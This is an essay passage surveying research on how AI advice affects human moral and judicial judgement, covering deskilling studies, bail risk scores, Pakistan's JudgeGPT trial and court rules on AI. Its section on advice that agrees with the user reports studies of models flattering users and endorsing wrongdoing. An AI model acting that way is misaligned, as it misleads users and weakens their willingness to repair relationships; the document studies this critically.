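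Marcoccia and colleagues think the same thing would happen in any field where an AI readily supplies a confident answer. That is plausible for moral questions, but they tested only film trivia, with an AI that was nearly always wrong. If the AI had usually been right, it would have been reasonable for people to stop saying "I don't know". Declining to answer also means something different in moral matters. The teacher whose phone was stolen has until the end of the day to decide whether to report the boy. If she admits in the morning that she doesn't know, she may ask a colleague about his circumstances at home, which she might never do if a chatbot had already given her a fluent answer. Her doubt no longer helps anyone if it lasts until the evening, when she has to decide.

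Experts don't always defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors kept their own judgement, but they would have scored better by deferring to GPT-4 more.

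### Advice that agrees with the user

Advice can also weaken judgement by confirming what someone already wants to believe. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models still took the person's side 51% of the time.

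Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how a model's flattery affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model, in an eight-turn chat. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the flattering model were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Telling these participants that a person had written the reply made no significant difference.

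The experiments compared one kind of model with another, rather than with no advice. They therefore don't show whether flattery made people more stubborn than they would have been alone, or whether the other model made them more willing to apologize. The second possibility is encouraging for supporters of machine advisers, because it would mean that a model that disagrees with people can do them good.

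However, people prefer the flattering model. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title calls this "dependence", but participants only stated an intention after one reply or one conversation, which doesn't show that anyone came to need the model. This preference still gives companies a reason to keep their models flattering. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Suttle and Lillis found that newer ones differ in how readily they give in to users.

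*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that people want more from advice than to hear that they are right. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who puts her family first might be offered a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. The first adviser would tell her to turn it down because her children need her. The second would also tell her to turn it down, but because this leaves her free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell her to accept it because the money will help her look after her family.

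When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third kind most often, 40% of the time. That was about 8 percentage points more often than the first kind and 10 points more often than the second, which gives the right advice for the wrong reasons. Participants were warier when the machine had a larger role. For new tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time if it would only be consulted, but 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf.

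This may mean that people like a challenge from someone who shares their values. But Park and colleagues inferred the "right" decision from the questionnaire, and a devoted mother may well want the promotion for her family's sake, so some participants may have chosen the third adviser because it agreed with them completely. The study also measured which adviser people liked, not how its advice affected their judgement. Its participants cared about reasons when they chose an adviser, whereas Krügel and colleagues' participants followed advice just as readily when it came without reasons.

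### Influence now and skill later

All these experiments measured people while the advice was in front of them or just after they had read it. A person may follow bad advice and still judge well on her own the next day, or may lose skill over years of getting only good advice. To measure moral deskilling, researchers would have to test people without the machine after long use and compare them with similar people who hadn't used one, which none of the experiments described so far did.

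In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues assigned 62 American military cadets to work with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation for three months, the longest period in any of these studies. Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The cadets chose first without advice, again after the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, and a third time after the assistant recommended minimizing civilian deaths.

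After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choices, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 ended where they had started. Months of working together didn't give the robot more influence than a human had, and a single piece of advice usually had no lasting effect. The cadets may also have taken the repeated questions as a sign that they should reconsider. They made their first choices without advice, but those choices can't show whether they had lost skill, because the study had no group that worked without an assistant and no test from before the three months.

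Medicine offers better evidence on skill, though not on moral skill. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. A 2025 study in Poland looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after it came into routine use. Sánchez reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period can't be ruled out as the cause, and Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than as proof.

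A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this last rate was no better or worse than the first.

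The Norwegian trial weakens the Polish result but does not overturn it. The Norwegian trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so they could have lost some skill unnoticed. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Most of the doctors had used the software for only one or two hundred procedures, whereas critics of AI worry about years of use.

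Moral judgement differs from colonoscopy in ways that limit the comparison. A doctor using this software still steers the instrument and watches the screen, so she keeps practising most of the skill, while a chatbot can answer a moral question entirely for the person asking. She also learns from laboratory tests whether what she removed was an adenoma, but people seldom get such clear feedback on their moral decisions and may not notice that they are getting worse. Both differences suggest that moral skill is at greater risk. On the other hand, doctors perform colonoscopies only at work, while people make moral judgements about their families, friends and neighbours every day, most of them without asking a machine.

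### An experiment on moral deskilling

Newly qualified teachers would be good participants for a direct test, because they face many moral decisions and are still learning to make them. Researchers could randomly assign 400 teachers to each of three groups for a school year. The first group would have an adviser that recommends what to do, the second a Socratic assistant that only asks questions, and the third an assistant that helps with lesson plans but declines moral questions. This sample size would give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

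All the teachers would take a test without any machine at the start of the year, at the end, and again six months later. There is often no agreed answer to mark their verdicts against, so examiners could instead record which teachers mention an important fact that a file includes without comment, such as a note that the boy who stole the phone has been missing lunch. They could also ask teachers to explain a decision and then apply the explanation to a slightly different case, which is Hills's test of moral understanding. Some files would leave out a fact that any sensible decision depends on, so the best answer would be "I don't know yet". The examiners marking the explanations wouldn't know which group each teacher belonged to.

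The researchers would also give the first group a few pieces of bad advice during the year, all about invented cases so that no real pupil suffered. This would show whether the teachers became better or worse at rejecting bad advice, which is a separate skill from judging alone.

If the deskilling argument is right, the first group should do worse than the third on the unaided tests. If Lara and Deckers are right about Socratic assistants, the second group should do best. If the first group does as well as the third, critics could still say that a year is too short, so it would help to follow the teachers for longer. The hardest part would be keeping the third group from using chatbots on their own phones. The researchers could ask them to log this use, but they should still compare the groups as assigned, because the teachers who turned to a chatbot might be those who already found moral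 decisions hardest.

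## What happens when judges work with AI

Judges have used AI in randomized trials while deciding real cases. In the largest trial, in Pakistan, more than a thousand trial judges received a chatbot built for their work. An earlier trial in Wisconsin gave a judge a statistical score for each arrested person. Both trials recorded what judges did with a machine's help, but neither tested how well they judged once they no longer had it.

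Many American judges already use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 60% of these used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 17% did so weekly and 5% daily. A third permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, while 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate of use may have been lower. But LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) dates the survey to late 2025, and use has probably grown since.

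We learn little about whether judges or AI are deciding cases by counting the judges who use it, because a judge who asks a chatbot for a synonym counts the same as one who asks it who should win. Researchers also need to see what judges ask and how their decisions change.

### Risk scores in bail hearings

American courts used statistical risk scores long before chatbots existed. The Public Safety Assessment gives an arrested person points for nine facts about age and criminal record, weighted by how strongly each fact was associated with misconduct in past cases. The totals estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released, and a fixed formula converts the totals into a recommendation.

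In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested this score in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, a judge either released the person on a signature or required cash bail, a deposit of money. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can observe the first kind but not the second, because nobody knows what a person who had to pay would otherwise have done. Random assignment gets round this. Let $C$ be the share of people from whom the judge requires cash bail, $F$ the share who misbehave after release on a signature, and $m$ the unknown share who would misbehave if the judge released everyone that way. The judge rightly requires bail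 from $m - F$, and so wrongly requires it from $C - (m - F)$. The total error rate is

$$E = F + C - (m - F) = C + 2F - m.$$

Chance makes $m$ about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, help to explain why.

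| | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

The judge agreed with the formula slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but became hardly any harsher. Always following the formula would have been worse, because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, made the same kind of mistake when the researchers gave it the same facts. The judge did no better with the score than without it, so the pair did not achieve complementarity. These were interim results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, had found hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women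 and stricter with men it rated as risky.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrule the scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score weakened over time, although the deskilling argument implies that judges would come to rely on it more.

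Judges who overrule an algorithm's score are sometimes wrong to do so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Both these judges and those who did worse considered information beyond the score. Those who did better were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, which predicts misconduct poorly. In Virginia, judges' departures from the score were associated with longer sentences for black defendants.

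A better algorithm might beat most judges. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which the review also covers, a more complex algorithm could have prevented up to 24.7% of crime by people on bail, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The Wisconsin trial is therefore evidence about one simple score, not machine prediction in general.

The evidence on risk scores leaves open whether judges will rely too much on chatbots. A score covers one factual question, and the judge still has to hear the parties, weigh their interests and give reasons. Judges can hand much of that interpretive work to a chatbot. Observers can also easily see when a judge has overruled a score, but when a judge edits a chatbot's draft, the final ruling doesn't show which ideas were the judge's own.

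### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.9 million cases were pending in its district courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, with the country's judiciary. Before answering a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and adds the ten most relevant passages to the question. It cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open and check.

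The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All had volunteered, and chance put them in one of three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

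Each course had six evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments. In the targeted course, judges practised legal research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check the assistant's sources because it might invent them.

Targeted training led judges to use the tool much more than generic training did. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. But the number of people who logged in at least once a month fell from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts. The logs don't show whether people who stopped logging in had given up on AI or moved to newer chatbots.

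In a survey about three months after the course, 55% of judges in the control group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 13 percentage points. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026) notes that lower courts had used tools such as ChatGPT informally, including in a juvenile bail matter in 2023. Comparisons between the groups therefore measure what JudgeGPT and its course added to the tools judges already had, and may miss harms or benefits that all AI tools share.

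### How much faster the courts became

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts in a typical district resolved 6.3% more cases. They used the first 487 judges to get JudgeGPT, who started in March 2024, and compared districts where these judges made up a large share of the bench with districts where they made up a small share or none. They could not compare the three groups on this measure because official records count cases by district rather than by judge and ended in 2024, before the generic and control groups began. They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had JudgeGPT and the training. In the median district, about 20% of judges did, which gives 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average of 29,200.

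Chance only partly determined which districts had many trained judges. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and a random half received access at once while the rest waited until September. The number who signed up in each district was not random, so a district with many keen volunteers may have been about to speed up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more and fewer trained judges had looked alike beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The judges who waited also had JudgeGPT for the last months of 2024, and their work may have added to the increase.

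The effect looks too large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3%, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Mehmood and colleagues put the gain at 38.5 cases a month per judge, on top of a usual 115. Yet from March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first group, people sent about 27 prompts a month per account. These figures imply more than one additional resolved case per prompt. That could happen if judges reused one answer in many routine cases, but it would be surprising for an assistant they used mainly for research and writing.

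Mehmood and colleagues also list the largest share of trained judges in any district as 48, although a share can't be greater than 1, and they don't explain why. If values like this went into the calculation, a few unusual districts could have strongly influenced the result. The estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time and when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, but the logarithm made it much less certain. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts to resolve more cases, but 6.3% is a rough estimate of the increase.

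Any real increase in the number of cases resolved matters a great deal to people waiting for a decision. A family that can't use its land until a court settles who owns it is harmed by delay, whatever the ruling. But the judges who used JudgeGPT reported spending no fewer hours on legal research or administration, so they don't seem to have used the time they saved to think harder about each case. If they resolved a third more cases in the same hours, each case got about a quarter less of their time.

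Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, which would save a net $38.50 in salaries for every dollar spent on running the tool. They stress that no court has cut its staff, and their estimate leaves out the costs of development, maintenance and support. Still, a government that accepted this calculation might see JudgeGPT as a reason to employ fewer judges rather than to give its current judges more time.

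### How good the rulings were

A court can clear its backlog by deciding badly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of lower quality. Appeals fell by less than 1% in districts where more judges had been trained. These were appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to find out how often higher courts overturn the rulings. The number of appeals also depends on whether losing parties can afford them, so a small fall is only weak evidence of better decisions.

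The judges also submitted about 4,000 of their own rulings from before and after the course. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that legal experts could not feasibly evaluate so many, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare earlier and later rulings by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of pairs for judges with targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group. But this analysis covered only 259 judges, and a stricter statistical test could not rule out that the difference arose by chance.

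Two Pakistani lawyers checked the method on 90 pairs. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71%. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second lawyer, although random choices would agree 50% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the lawyers and the model read only the rulings, without the evidence or the parties' arguments. If a judge upheld the cancellation of the market trader's licence without mentioning that she had been in hospital, the ruling might still be clear, orderly and well reasoned, and nobody could see the omission without the file. This measure of quality works best for detecting improvements in writing, which are also the improvements language models are best at making.

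Mehmood and colleagues found no significant change in the length or readability of rulings, or in how judges wrote about women or Islam. In an appendix on ethics, they warn that access to AI without targeted training may lower quality, but they found no such drop. Few judges in the generic group submitted rulings, so the trial could easily have missed a drop.

### Whose judgement the rulings express

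Judges' conversations with JudgeGPT are better evidence of who did the judging than the rulings are. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model classify what each judge wanted from a conversation. The table gives averages across 805 judges.

| What the judge wanted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the law | 55% |
| A decision, reasoning or a ruling, with little guidance from the judge | 18% |
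| Text that carried out what the judge had already decided | 17% |
| Feedback on the judge's own draft or reasoning | 4% |

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most conversations, but in 18% the user asked it to do part of the judging, which is a lot for a court. People held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026, so if heavy users delegated as often as others, about 24,000 conversations included such a request. In one, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what the outcome should be. Another judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

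These judges may not have followed the answers. Some may already have reached a view and wanted to compare it with JudgeGPT's answer. The classification used only the judges' messages, and Mehmood and colleagues didn't match conversations to the rulings that followed. We can tell from the logs how often judges asked for a decision, but not how often they adopted one.

Zheng wants judges to use a machine as a foil, testing their own views against it. The closest use in the logs is asking for feedback, which judges rarely did. Testing a view this way saves no time, so a judge with hundreds of pending cases has little reason to do it unless the court requires it.

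Judges who had targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text than judges who had only generic training, and less for open legal questions, where it is most likely to invent an answer. They also seem to have been more likely to decide first and then ask for the wording. If so, a short course can affect whether judges using the same software decide for themselves or leave the decision to it.

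A detection tool attributed about 15% of the text in the control group's rulings to AI, and about 8 percentage points more for judges who had used JudgeGPT after targeted training. These percentages do not establish who decided the cases. A judge who dictates a result and its reasons can let AI write every sentence and still have made the decision. Another might write the whole ruling personally after asking a chatbot who should win.

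The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has a larger role, drafting the award for a human arbitrator to approve. How much judging human arbitrators do depends on whether they study the file or simply sign. The association could help show which is happening by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome and how long they spend on each file. Arbitrators might rarely change the outcome because the drafts are good, so outside experts would also need to check a sample of the approved awards.

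### What a court trial would need to measure

Neither trial shows that judge and machine together judge better than either alone. In Wisconsin, the judge did as well without the score. In Pakistan, the researchers never had JudgeGPT decide the cases by itself, so the trial cannot show whether judges using it did better than JudgeGPT alone. The Pakistani trial measured speed and some aspects of quality, but not whether judges kept their ability to work without JudgeGPT, because those with access could still use it when they wrote their later rulings.

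In a more informative trial, judges would write down a provisional result and their main reason for it before reading the AI assistant's answer to the same file. Researchers could then count how often judges changed their minds and assess whether the changes were improvements. They would also know how the judge and the assistant would each have decided alone. They should do this only in a random sample of cases, because writing down a view first may itself make judges more careful, and the trial should also record how judges normally work.

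To assess the results, experienced lawyers would have to read whole files without knowing how each ruling was made. Suppose unaided judges make a serious mistake in 20% of cases and AI reduces this to 17%. A trial would need about 2,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the cases came from only a few judges. At an hour per file, that is over 5,000 hours of reading. Researchers could reduce the reading by concentrating on cases in which judge and machine disagreed, since only those cases can show whether the judge was right to overrule the machine.

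Some of the files should contain a fact that the rule doesn't cover but a fair judge would consider, like the trader's stay in hospital. That would test whether judges who read a machine's summary first are more likely to miss such facts, and whether the machine flags them.

A court could measure judges' unaided ability by switching the assistant off in randomly chosen weeks over several years. It would be good evidence of deskilling if their work in those weeks got worse from year to year while the work of judges who had never had the assistant did not. The comparison works only if judges don't turn to another chatbot in those weeks, and the Pakistani survey suggests that many would. Researchers might therefore have to test judges under supervision, using invented case files. They should track new judges separately, because new judges have the most left to learn.

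Researchers also need to find out whether judges can answer for their rulings. A few weeks after a case, they could ask the judge to explain the result without notes, and then to say whether it would change if one fact were different. For example, would the trader have kept her licence if her brother hadn't phoned the market office? Judges who decide more than a hundred cases a month will forget some of them, so researchers should ask the same questions about rulings made without AI. They could also ask losing parties whether the ruling dealt with their main argument, since the parties know what they argued and the judge owes them an answer.

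## Conditions under which machines support human judgement

Courts and legislators have begun to regulate judges' use of AI without waiting for trials of that kind. Nearly all the rules require a human to decide, but they contain much less about how to stop that human from simply agreeing with the machine.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that help judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. According to *Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The duties that come with the high-risk classification have not yet taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus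 on Artificial Intelligence*, it postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027.

The commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) of the Council of Europe, an organization separate from the EU, adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* in December 2025. The guidelines go further than the Act in saying what judges should do themselves, and several passages show how easily a safeguard can become a formality.

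### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

A judge who writes down a provisional decision and her main reason for it before seeing the machine's answer can then compare the two. Otherwise, she may anchor on the machine's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little.

Making a judgement before seeing an AI's answer does not remove anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples on their own, then again after seeing an AI system's estimate. When first estimates were the same, an AI estimate ten points higher raised the final estimate by 4.4 points on average. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. By comparison, Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the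 way towards someone else's advice. Wolff's participants also often gave up a moral decision they had already made.

The written first view is still useful as a record because it shows when a judge changed her mind. She or an appeal court can then ask whether the machine gave her a good reason to.

Designers have tried other ways to make people think before they accept an answer, such as asking them why the AI might be wrong. They call this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing made people rely on the machine more. It also warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts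 them too often.

Teachers can delay the use of AI in a lesson. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a course in which students reasoned by themselves before consulting AI at two fixed points. The students came to see that the timing mattered. Researchers have yet to compare this order systematically with others, such as consulting AI first or only at the end.

The AI Act gives developers a reason to build tools that judges use after drafting a decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, even if it handles only small claims. But a system can avoid this classification if it compares the judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts the draft doesn't address, provided it doesn't assess credibility or suggest how to resolve a question. If a judge had upheld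 the cancellation of the market trader's licence without mentioning her stay in hospital, such a tool could have pointed out the omission and left him to decide what it meant.

People may be readier to accept a machine than a human in the role of upholding moral rules that somebody else has set. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more highly than humans in this role. Participants were also less inclined to suspect the AI of ulterior motives. The studies concerned companies and their customers, so people in court might react differently.

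If a judge who knows that a full draft is coming just types "appeal dismissed" and waits for it, recording a first view becomes a formality. Requiring a reason helps a little, though "the rule applies" would fit hundreds of files. A court could instead ask for the fact that most favours the losing side, which a judge can't supply without reading the file.

### Arguments and questions instead of a verdict

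Socratic assistants are designed to give no verdict, so that users have none to copy. A court could apply this idea by having a machine set out the best case for each side.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, tested two kinds of AI partner in group discussions. They gave 217 university students a dilemma about a self-driving car, which could swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, protect the passenger, or choose at random. Each student decided alone, discussed the case by text for ten minutes in a group of three, then decided alone again. In some groups the third member was secretly GPT-5, playing either a supportive teammate who looked for agreement or a contrarian who questioned what the others wrote. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate detected it.

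The researchers scored each student's reasoning by the share of claims that came with a reason or a qualification:

| Third member of the group | Groups | Reasoning score | Estimated chance of changing one's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Supportive AI | 29 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Contrarian AI | 33 | 0.77 | 30% |

The supportive AI's advantage was statistically significant, but its size could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.18. The contrarian AI made no detectable difference to the score, which doesn't support the idea that opposition sharpens reasoning. However, Jin and colleagues found signs that it widened the range of values people discussed. The differences in how often students changed their choices could easily be due to chance.

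The score is also a limited measure of judgement because it counted a bad reason as much as a good one. Students with an AI teammate were in groups of two humans rather than three, which may itself have affected how they argued. When students justified their decisions alone ten minutes later, their reasoning was not detectably more complex in any of the three conditions. The supportive AI may therefore have improved the conversation without improving how students reasoned on their own.

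Another design shows people the evidence and withholds the recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this with several other designs among 290 people who had to say whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI, some received its recommendation, with or without extra information, and some explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. The experiment used two measures that courts could borrow. If $H$ is the share of real instances a person finds, $F$ is the share of other cases in which she wrongly reports one, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

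$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

The first measures how well she tells the cases apart. The second measures how much evidence she needs before she says yes.

Suppose a judge working alone spots 84% of the cases in which a rule has an unjust result, and wrongly sees injustice in 16% of the rest. With a machine's help, she spots 93% but wrongly sees injustice in 31% of the rest. Her $d'$ is about 2 both times, so she is no better at telling unjust results from just ones. Her $c$ has fallen from 0 to about −0.5, which means she is more inclined to see injustice whether or not it is there. A court that counted only the injustices she caught would wrongly conclude that the machine had improved her judgement.

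The "Habermas Machine" of 2024, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, applies AI to group deliberation. Participants write their opinions on a political question, and one language model drafts statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The participants criticize the resulting statement, and the system revises it.

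*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards and that participants approved more of the statements revised after their criticism than of the first ones. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. The machine's lead was modest, since a tie would have been 50%, and people may prefer a statement because it is well phrased. But the design kept participants reasoning, because they had to state their own opinions before they saw the machine's text and could object to it.

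Critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas valued. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of target, training data and method of combining opinions already contains a view of what deliberation is for. A group could settle on a vague sentence that everybody accepts because it avoids the disagreement, and the system would count this as a success.

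In later work, AI systems deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. AI representatives would spare them that effort, which could give a voice to people who lack the time to take part, such as someone with two jobs. But using representatives would also remove most of the practice in moral reasoning that the earlier system gave people, so it helps representation more than judgement.

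### Reasons that count

A ruling is harder for the losing party to contest when the reasons given for a machine's answer may not be the ones that produced it, or when a machine may have written the judge's reasons.

In its guidelines, CEPEJ says that courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Applied strictly, this would exclude the chatbots judges now use, because their explanations don't reliably show what caused their answers. But the same guidelines recommend language models for summaries and drafts, so courts will probably read the requirement loosely. CEPEJ's requirement that systems indicate the source of each statement is more practical, because a judge can open a cited decision and see whether it supports the point, regardless of how the machine came to cite it.

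Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI system's mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research showing that they can make people accept right and wrong recommendations alike. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of AI advice affected how often people followed it when it was right, but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected it when it was wrong. CEPEJ also warns developers against making systems as persuasive as possible, and a fluent explanation may persuade people more than it informs them.

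Judges' use of AI in writing their own reasons is easier to regulate, and Quebec's courts have adopted one of the strictest rules. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* reports that judges there may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or formulate the reasons for a decision. Judges lose any time that machine drafting would save, but they keep the work of writing, in which they discover that an argument they found convincing does not hold up when written out.

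A less restrictive approach would let judges use AI for more tasks but require them to give fuller reasons when they do. Marra, Pulito and colleagues, in *A Procedural Idea of Decision-making in the Context of Symbiotic AI*, propose this "reinforced motivation" as a condition for accepting decisions made with AI. They argue that symbiosis between humans and AI should be judged by the procedure that leads to a decision, including whether the people affected have a voice and can understand the result.

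Fuller reasons are no safeguard if the machine writes them too. A language model can turn two pages into six in seconds, and the longer version may look more carefully considered. CEPEJ gives parties the right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped with, so the trader's lawyer would at least know where to look. But the lawyer would learn nothing from the disclosure if every ruling carried the same sentence about AI assistance and human review.

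### Cases decided without the machine

Biologists distinguish facultative symbiosis, in which each partner can live without the other, from obligatory symbiosis, in which it can't. Marra and colleagues suggest classifying AI systems in the same way. A court that wants its partnership with AI to stay facultative has to keep deciding some cases without AI.

The existing rules select these cases by seriousness or difficulty. CEPEJ wants full human judicial intervention, with AI limited to technical support, in any case that affects fundamental rights, involves children or could deprive someone of liberty. It also says that courts should not entrust AI with cases that need a new interpretation of the law, and that only humans should decide whether a law is constitutional. The appeal in Cartagena concerned a disabled child's access to health care, so under these guidelines Padilla should not have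 asked ChatGPT whether courts ought to grant such claims.

These choices protect the parties in serious cases but do less to protect judges' skill. CEPEJ would try AI first on payment orders, small claims and standardized fines, where all the evidence is in documents. New judges learn what an ordinary case looks like from these files. Some of the files, like the trader's, are also less ordinary than they seem.

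A court could therefore also have judges decide a random sample of ordinary cases without the machine. A Pakistani trial judge usually resolved 115 cases a month, so one in ten would mean 11 or 12 unaided decisions a month. Nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain a skill, but random selection would let the court find out by comparing those decisions with the others. It would also stop judges from choosing the easiest cases to decide unaided.

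iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* describes a circular that names the danger directly. It warns judges of "intellectual or technological dependence" and restricts AI to preparatory, technical and research tasks. But preparation can influence a decision too, since a judge who works from the machine's summary of a file has not really decided the case unaided.

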